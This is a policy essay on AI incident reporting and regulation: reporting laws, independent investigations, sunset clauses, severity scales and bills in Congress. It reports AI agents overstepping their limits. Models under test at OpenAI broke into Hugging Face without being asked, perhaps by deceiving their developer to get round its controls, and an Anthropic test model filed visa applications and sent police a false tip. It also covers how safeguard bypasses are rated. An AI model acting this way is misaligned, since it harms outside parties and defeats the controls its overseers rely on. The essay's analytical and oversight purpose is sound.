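A confidential system can hide negligence. A surgeon who operated drunk, or an airline that skipped repairs to save money, would benefit from an inquiry whose evidence stays secret. Victims also object because they want to know who did what, and why. When Parliament debated the English protection, the patients' charity Action against Medical Accidents criticised it for allowing investigators to know things about a patient's death that the family could not.

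The usual reply is that these protections don't cover recklessness. Both NASA's scheme and the Danish law exclude deliberate acts, and evidence that existed before anyone spoke to an investigator stays available. In England a family can still see the medical records, a coroner can question the nurse, and hospitals have a separate legal duty to tell patients about serious harm.

This reply works better for near-misses than for deaths. NASA's waiver and the Danish protection both end when there is an accident, so they rarely keep answers from victims. But this means two controllers who make the same error are treated differently if only one error leads to an accident, and that kind of judgement by results made officials defensive in the first place. English investigators protect people even when a patient has died, so the objection is stronger there. The High Court route only partly answers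 it, because a grieving family would have to find a lawyer before it could ask.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reckless. Safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who makes that decision matters more than where they draw the line. A prosecutor who knows that 92 people died will find the same descent more reckless than a fellow pilot who does not know this. If the profession decides instead, colleagues may forgive too much.

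The argument for protection is also stronger for individuals than for companies. A tired engineer who misconfigures a test gains nothing from the mistake, while a company saves money by isolating its tests poorly. Shielding the engineer's account of the mistake would help investigators, but shielding the company from paying for the damage would remove one of its reasons to prevent it.

### What AI developers must report

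Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other sectors to propose a mixture of compulsory, voluntary and public reports for AI. Aviation combines compulsory reports of accidents with voluntary reports of mistakes. Reporting under the main AI laws so far is almost entirely compulsory.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | The same four |
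| Deadline | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm. "Without undue delay" for the most capable general models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives it | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for general models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
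| Who else may see it | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules | The legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | Other government bodies, including the attorney general |
| Protection for staff who report | EU whistleblower law | Whistleblower rules written for AI developers | General labour law only |

California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish an anonymous yearly summary from 2027, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's summaries start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York also has penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports. Penalties for failing to report are unusual elsewhere.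 *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions, two of them from the EU, that set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

The staff protections in the table are whistleblower protections, which cover employees who report somebody else's wrongdoing. In aviation, NASA's scheme protects people who report their own mistakes. None of the three AI laws offers that protection to an engineer or a company.

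Small fines alone give companies little reason to report incidents candidly. In an invented example, a candid report would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits, and hiding the incident would cost the same $20 million plus a $1 million fine if it came out. A company that cared only about money would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 20/21, or about 95%. If the law kept the report itself out of court, and this cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, the company would report whenever it thought the chance was above 2/21, or about 10%. Without that protection, the fine would have to be about $190 million to have the same effect. The example leaves out the loss of customers' trust when a company is caught hiding an incident, which is another reason to report.

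### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face break-in

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a reportable incident. Three of the definition's four categories require large-scale death, injury or damage, and Hugging Face suffered no such harm.

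The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The break-in meets the condition about testing fairly well, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not asked for an attack on a real company. It is doubtful that the break-in meets the other two conditions, deception and increased risk. The models may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available to finish the task. And an intrusion with limited damage is far from the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses that count as a catastrophe under these laws.

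Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that, under the fourth category, a company has to know whether its model was deceptive and whether the danger has grown before it must report anything. Reports are meant to let others find that out. A company that fears blame will settle each doubt in its own favour.

European law might not have done better. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that EU rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that the EU definition of an incident also requires harm to have already happened. Some proposals have a similar gap, including *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power but would apply only after a developer has deployed a system.

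Arnold and Llerena would have companies report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would allow slower, periodic reports for most events, and anonymous, combined reports so that companies don't suffer for looking hard for problems. They also want the authorities to be able to demand details, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short description.

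Federal agencies have since adopted a broader definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance from October that covers any significant action that nobody instructed and that defeats an operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The guidance also defines near-misses and opens channels for reporting both kinds of event. The break-in would very probably count. However, the guidance is voluntary. A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Congress has passed no law to enforce that.

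The reports would go to the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which had shut Anthropic's best models out of the market in June, so AI companies might hesitate to report, much as pilots did in 1975. Hoefer also warns that a more candid report is more useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove what a company knew.

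Some companies report anyway. In October, Anthropic told the government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model had also sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not notice until late September. The police complained about the delay, a criticism Anthropic would not have faced if it had said nothing.

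### Outsiders at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study its July incident, although no law required it to. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined how the models had behaved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms under which the three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the scope, and OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI provided more than 70,000 of the models' messages and about 1,300 full records of their reasoning and actions. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. METR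 could describe the terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

METR said that, apart from the cuts marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice when it raised gaps in the data, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. But METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement while drafting the report and agreeing to cuts. Investigators who depend on companies to invite them after future accidents have a reason to soften their criticism.

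The limits on scope may matter more than the cuts. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also did not cover the warning signs that OpenAI's staff had seen in late May, although the NTSB would have started with those missed warnings. The public knows about them only because OpenAI chose to disclose them, in a report that METR did not see before publication.

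### What an AI investigation board would need

Arnold and Llerena have called for a federal body like the NTSB, with power to demand documents and testimony. In remarks reported by Common Dreams, they pointed out that the only people who examined the July incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". A board could begin by copying the aviation rules that require companies to preserve evidence and that keep the board's conclusions out of lawsuits. Other parts of the aviation system took decades to build.

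Every airliner carries a standard flight recorder that survives a crash, but each AI company decides what to log and how long to keep it. The October guidance recommends, but does not require, logs that reveal any tampering. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would let them rerun an incident many times to see what changes the result, which air investigators can't do with a crash.

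Secrecy would be harder to manage than in aviation, because an AI model's records can reveal how its maker trained it, while airlines do not compete over how their engines fail. OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of the models' reasoning word for word. A board would need to see everything but publish less than the NTSB does, so the public would have to take more on trust.

Another constraint is that few people outside the companies can do this work. METR's team had so much material that it relied heavily on AI tools it called "often-unreliable". METR estimates that a thorough inquiry could take weeks or months. That is quicker than an NTSB investigation, but developers may have replaced the model by then.

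A board also needs someone to act on its recommendations. The NTSB can send its findings to the FAA, which can order every airline to comply. No regulator can order every American AI company to change how it isolates its tests, so a board would have to persuade each company or Congress.

In 2022 the Biden administration set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to study major cyberattacks. It could not compel evidence, and some members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties proposed a new board in November 2026, during a run of technology outages. A president would find it harder to dissolve the new board in the middle of an inquiry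 if Congress created it by law and gave its members fixed terms.

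## Rules built to change on evidence instead of headlines

Knowing why a failure happened does not settle how far to change the rules or when to change them back. Legislators can make parts of that decision before an incident puts anyone under pressure.

The threshold model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of such rules. The regulator that judges 1,000 products a year, 50 of them harmful, loses 309 units a year at the best threshold, or about 1,236 over four years. Suppose an incident leads it to give permissive errors three times their true weight for one year, and then, as interest fades, a third of their true weight for the next three. It loses 376 units in the first year and 378 in each of the others, for a total of 1,510, or about 22% more.

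The strict year doesn't make up for the lax ones, because being too strict also causes losses. If a regulator kept its threshold at the four-year average of 1.25, its losses would be only about 6% above the minimum possible. A steady rule that is somewhat wrong can therefore do much less damage than one that swings around the right level.

This assumes that the true harm from each kind of error and the share of products that are harmful stay the same. If a new capability really tripled the harm from each permissive error, a regulator that kept its threshold fixed would lose about 25% more than one that adjusted it. The rules therefore have to allow the threshold to change when the harm from errors changes.

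### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A mandatory review clause is weaker because it requires someone to study the rule by a set date but leaves the rule in force whatever they find.

Romano argues for sunset clauses because better evidence about a crisis law arrives in the years after Congress passes it. By then, repeal needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a provision can survive even if Congress would not pass it again. With an expiry date, the provision lapses unless its supporters win another vote.

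The Patriot Act is a fair test of expiry dates, because Congress passed it about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress put an expiry date on 16 of the new surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was Section 215, which the government had used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. After Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013, Congress had to vote before the power next expired, and in 2015 it ended the bulk collection. It let the expanded power lapse in 2020. The expiry dates only delayed permanence for most of the powers, but they mattered for Section 215, on which damaging evidence had come out.

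Expiry dates have worked more smoothly for drug review. The user fees that pay for the FDA's reviewers expire every five years, and Congress has used the renewals to shorten deadlines and add safety powers. The FDA and drug companies both have strong reasons to avoid a lapse, since the agency would lose staff and companies would wait longer for decisions.

The main objection is that a sunset clause favours organised opponents, who only have to prevent a vote to end the rule. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. If Dodd-Frank had carried an expiry date, the banks that spent years lobbying for the 2018 changes could have waited for it to run out, as Coffee's account of fading public anger would predict.

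Organised groups can also keep a law in force past its expiry date. In 2002 Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance that was meant to last three years, and it has renewed the backstop at least four times with the support of insurers and property owners. An expiry date helps whichever side is better organised when the date arrives. Congress could reduce that advantage by having the rule revert to a milder version instead of lapsing, and by ordering an independent study shortly before the vote.

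Expiry can also lead to stricter rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, after which Congress would have had to act again to keep overriding them.

### Bank capital that rises with credit

A formula can change a rule without a vote. The best-known attempt at this is the countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors, agreed on in 2010. The buffer is designed to tighten in good times and ease in bad ones, so banks build up extra capital during a credit boom and may draw it down in a crisis.

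To set it, officials start with total lending to households and firms as a percentage of national income. They subtract the long-run trend of that figure, and the difference is the credit gap. The guide is then

buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2)

as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points, and it normally stops rising at 2.5%, when the gap reaches 10. If credit stands at 160% of national income and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £2.5 billion of capital. Banks normally get a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

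The pandemic was the first big test.

| Place | Highest level before the pandemic | After the cuts of March 2020 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0 | 2% |
| Britain | 1% | 0 | 2% |
| Germany | 0 (0.25% was due in July 2020) | 0 | 0.75% |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officials could release the buffer only where they had already raised it, and there they did so within days. It is hard to say how much extra lending resulted, because governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were cutting interest rates in the same weeks.

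Part of the reason is the formula, which compares credit with its trend. Rapid credit growth before 2008 had raised that trend, so lending in the United States, Spain and Britain looked low for years afterwards. British officials used their own judgement and raised their buffer anyway. In March 2019 the Federal Reserve's board voted 4–1 to keep the American buffer at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting. Defenders of the decision reasonably argued that stress tests already made large American banks hold plenty of capital.

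The guide is not binding, so an official who raises the buffer during a boom has to defend the decision personally to banks and borrowers, who can see what it costs them. The study of macroprudential rules for the European Systemic Risk Board found regulators reluctant to do that just before elections. A formula protects officials from blame only if they have to follow it, and then they have to follow it even when it is wrong.

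Britain has since adopted a simpler approach, treating 2% as the normal level so that it has something to release in a crisis without having to spot the boom first.

AI regulators have no equivalent of the credit gap. A formula for AI could use, for example, the share of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that succeed in a standard test. But these tests are a few years old at most, and companies could train their models to pass them. Even the credit gap, which is based on decades of data, was misleading for most of the 2010s.

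### Agreeing in advance how bad a failure is

After the June export controls, Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass of a model's safeguards calls for action. It began drafting a scale with four criteria, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scores below, from 0 to 3, are invented because the proposal set none. In the example, which is also invented, someone posts a sentence on a public forum that gets a model to write working attack code for one brand of office router.

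| Criterion | What it asks | The router case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take the user beyond existing tools? | Weaker models fail, though a specialist could write the code in a week | 2 |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | One brand of router | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into an attack? | It works on the first try | 3 |
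| Discoverability | How easily can others get hold of it? | Anyone can read the post | 3 |

The router case scores 9 out of 12. If free tools could already write the same code, capability gain would drop to 0, but the total would still be 7, more than half the maximum, even though an attacker would have gained nothing. Multiplying the capability gain score by the sum of the other three handles this better. The router case then gets 2 × 7 = 14 out of a possible 27, and the harmless version gets 0. Whoever finishes the scale will have to decide how to combine the four scores, because that determines which findings set off an alarm.

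Capability gain is also the criterion Anthropic and the government would have disagreed on in June. Anthropic's tests put Amazon's bypass near the bottom on this criterion. Officials had no quick way to check this, and Anthropic's best products were at stake. A rating would be more credible if it came from CAISI, the government's testing centre.

Nuclear power has had a severity scale, running from 1 to 7, since 1990. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says this kind of vocabulary lets different organisations interpret an event quickly, without arguing over terms in the middle of a crisis. The first rating can still be wrong. Japan's regulators first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, then raised it to 5, and a month after the accident to 7.

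A scale can also get stuck. In 2002 the United States introduced a five-level colour code for the threat of terrorism, and in nine years the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. Anyone who lowered it shortly before an attack would have been blamed, while leaving it at yellow carried no comparable risk. Officials also had not published a test for moving between levels. The system that replaced it in 2011 issues alerts with expiry dates.

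Mengesha would go further and have AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans before an incident. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organization would then do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, and a company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond. If the Commerce Department had filed such a plan before June, Anthropic would have known how the department meant to treat a reported bypass. Nobody has tried the scheme for AI. Mengesha expects companies to resist it because precise triggers limit their freedom. Triggers set too low would also cause false alarms, which damage the scheme's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

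### Officials who are hard to remove

Leaver found that American utility commissioners reviewed prices more often when they had longer terms, which is some of the best evidence that job security changes decisions. The timid choice for those commissioners was to do nothing, while for a drug or AI regulator after an incident it may be to block everything. Longer terms ought to help there too, though Leaver's data can't show that they do.

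Formal independence gives regulators less protection than it appears to on paper. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve 14-year terms, but its vice chair for supervision holds that post for four. Michael Barr gave up the post early in 2025, a year and a half before the term ended, to avoid a dispute with the new administration over whether it could remove him. The longer term protected his seat on the board, where he stayed, but did little to protect the capital plan he had championed, which regulators withdrew within about a year.

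Long terms can also lock in a mistake, because in the threshold model steadiness helps only if the threshold is roughly right. A regulator who is too strict by a factor of three and can't be removed loses 22% more every year, just as the swinging one does. Independence from politicians also doesn't protect a regulator from industry influence. Before 2008, credit rating agencies did not answer to politicians, yet they gave top ratings to mortgage bonds whose issuers were paying them.

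The same problem is about to arise in AI, where auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit will have a reason to be lenient. The White House task force on AI has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### Counting both errors

Publishing both permissive and restrictive errors should move a regulator closer to the right threshold, because it gives restrictive errors some of the publicity they usually lack.

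An AI company can easily measure its restrictive errors. If it reviews 2,000 blocked requests and finds that 1,800 were harmless, it knows the share to within about 1.3 percentage points. Permissive errors are much harder to find. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 2.3% of those, about two dangerous requests get through for every million allowed. A review of 2,000 allowed requests would almost certainly find neither. The company has to plant dangerous test requests, including disguised ones, and publish how many get through.

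Drug and food regulators have the opposite problem, because they have to estimate the benefits lost to a ban or a delay, as Wardell and Lasagna did for the drug lag. Governments could do the same for AI by comparing two countries that treat the same model differently. They could also let a small group of vetted users keep using a blocked model and record what those users achieve with it, as the partial release of Mythos 5 on 26 June would have allowed.

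Raw counts of a regulator's errors can mislead. At the best threshold in the model, the regulator blocks 157 safe products and lets about 8 harmful ones through. The two kinds of error do almost the same total damage, because letting a harmful product through does 20 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. A newspaper that compared only the counts would call the regulator absurdly strict. A useful account needs an estimate of harm next to each count, and someone other than the regulator should make that estimate.

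The nearest existing model is the yearly report to Congress, required by American law, on the costs and benefits of major federal rules. It is not encouraging, because agencies make most of the estimates before a rule takes effect and seldom check them afterward.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The strongest objection to all these designs is that they treat the two errors as comparable. If a model helps someone release an engineered virus, the deaths can't be undone, whereas users of a wrongly blocked model can have it back the next month. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations wrote in a September letter to Senate leaders that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). Anyone who believes this will not want officials to wait for a severity score before acting.

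A fast halt can be the best decision even on weak evidence. Suppose officials see a 1% chance that a newly found flaw leads to an irreversible disaster within 45 days, and that the disaster would cause 5,000 units of harm. Switching the model off for those 45 days would cause its users 20 units of harm. Leaving it on has an expected harm of 50 units, so the halt is worth it, even though it will turn out to have been unnecessary 99 times out of 100.

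Then two weeks of testing lower the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm is now 5 units every 45 days, while the halt causes a loss of 20 over the same period. If officials keep the halt for another year, the net loss is about 15 units in each of eight periods, or 120 in all, which is more than the expected harm from the original disaster. They have a strong incentive to keep it anyway, because an official who lifts a ban just before an attack will have to explain why they signed the order.

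If a ban has an expiry date, the model comes back unless someone gives written reasons for extending the ban. If officials also state at the start what test must be met to lift the ban, the company knows what it has to fix, and the official who lifts the ban can point to the test as a defence. Stating the test early also makes it harder to add new demands later.

This answers only part of the objection. Officials who are frightened enough will renew the halt, and a badly chosen test may be impossible to pass or far too easy. The halt can also expire before anyone knows whether the danger has passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. The evaluation requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff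 to finish on time. Where harm may be irreversible, a better default would be to let the halt lapse only once the test has been run, and to penalize the agency if it runs the test late.

### Three bills in Congress

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked the administration to help write a lasting framework into law, arguing that clear standards would still let the government act quickly on genuine risks. By early December there were three serious attempts at such a framework. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

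The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan published in July has the most detailed plan for temporary halts. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met those conditions. At a hearing, the secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

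Under these rules, the secretary would have needed to show in June 2026 that the models posed a risk of imminent catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Going by Anthropic's account of Amazon's bypass, he would have struggled to show anything close to that. He would also have had to give Congress published reasons for the halt. But the bill makes this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, and Lutnick's letter gave a different ground, the use of the models by foreign military intelligence. He might still have been able to use export controls.

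Other parts of the July version fit the designs less well. Its spending and revenue thresholds are fixed in dollars, so, like Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold, they would cover more companies each year as the industry grew. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The commerce secretary would appoint the new regulator. However, the bill orders the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term, to report annually on whether the outside assessors are still independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this as a sign that legislators remember the lessons of finance.

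 Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws, so other parts may have changed too.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require any company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Keeping models off the market until they are approved protects against irreversible harm, but it puts officials in the same position as those at the FDA, who are rarely blamed for waiting.

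The SAFE AI Act, whose one Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises due process and emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on Bureau of AI's compliance blog, objects that summaries of the proposal do not specify what evidence would meet that standard.

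In the table, "none described" means that the feature does not appear in Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's July summary, or the announcement of the SAFE AI Act.

| Feature | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts that expire | After 45 or 90 days | None described | None described |
| Stated test for lifting a halt | Yes | None described | None described |
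| Expiry date for the law itself | None described | None described | None described |
| Adjustment by formula | No, but officials can raise the size thresholds | None described | Possible, through limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Severity scale | A single line for catastrophe | None described | None described |
| Fixed term for the regulator | None described | None described | None described |
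| Account of both errors | In part. Assessors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk | None described | None described |

Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that the commerce secretary would get the power to halt models almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, officials could stop a model without the evaluators and standards meant to guide that decision, much as they could in June 2026.
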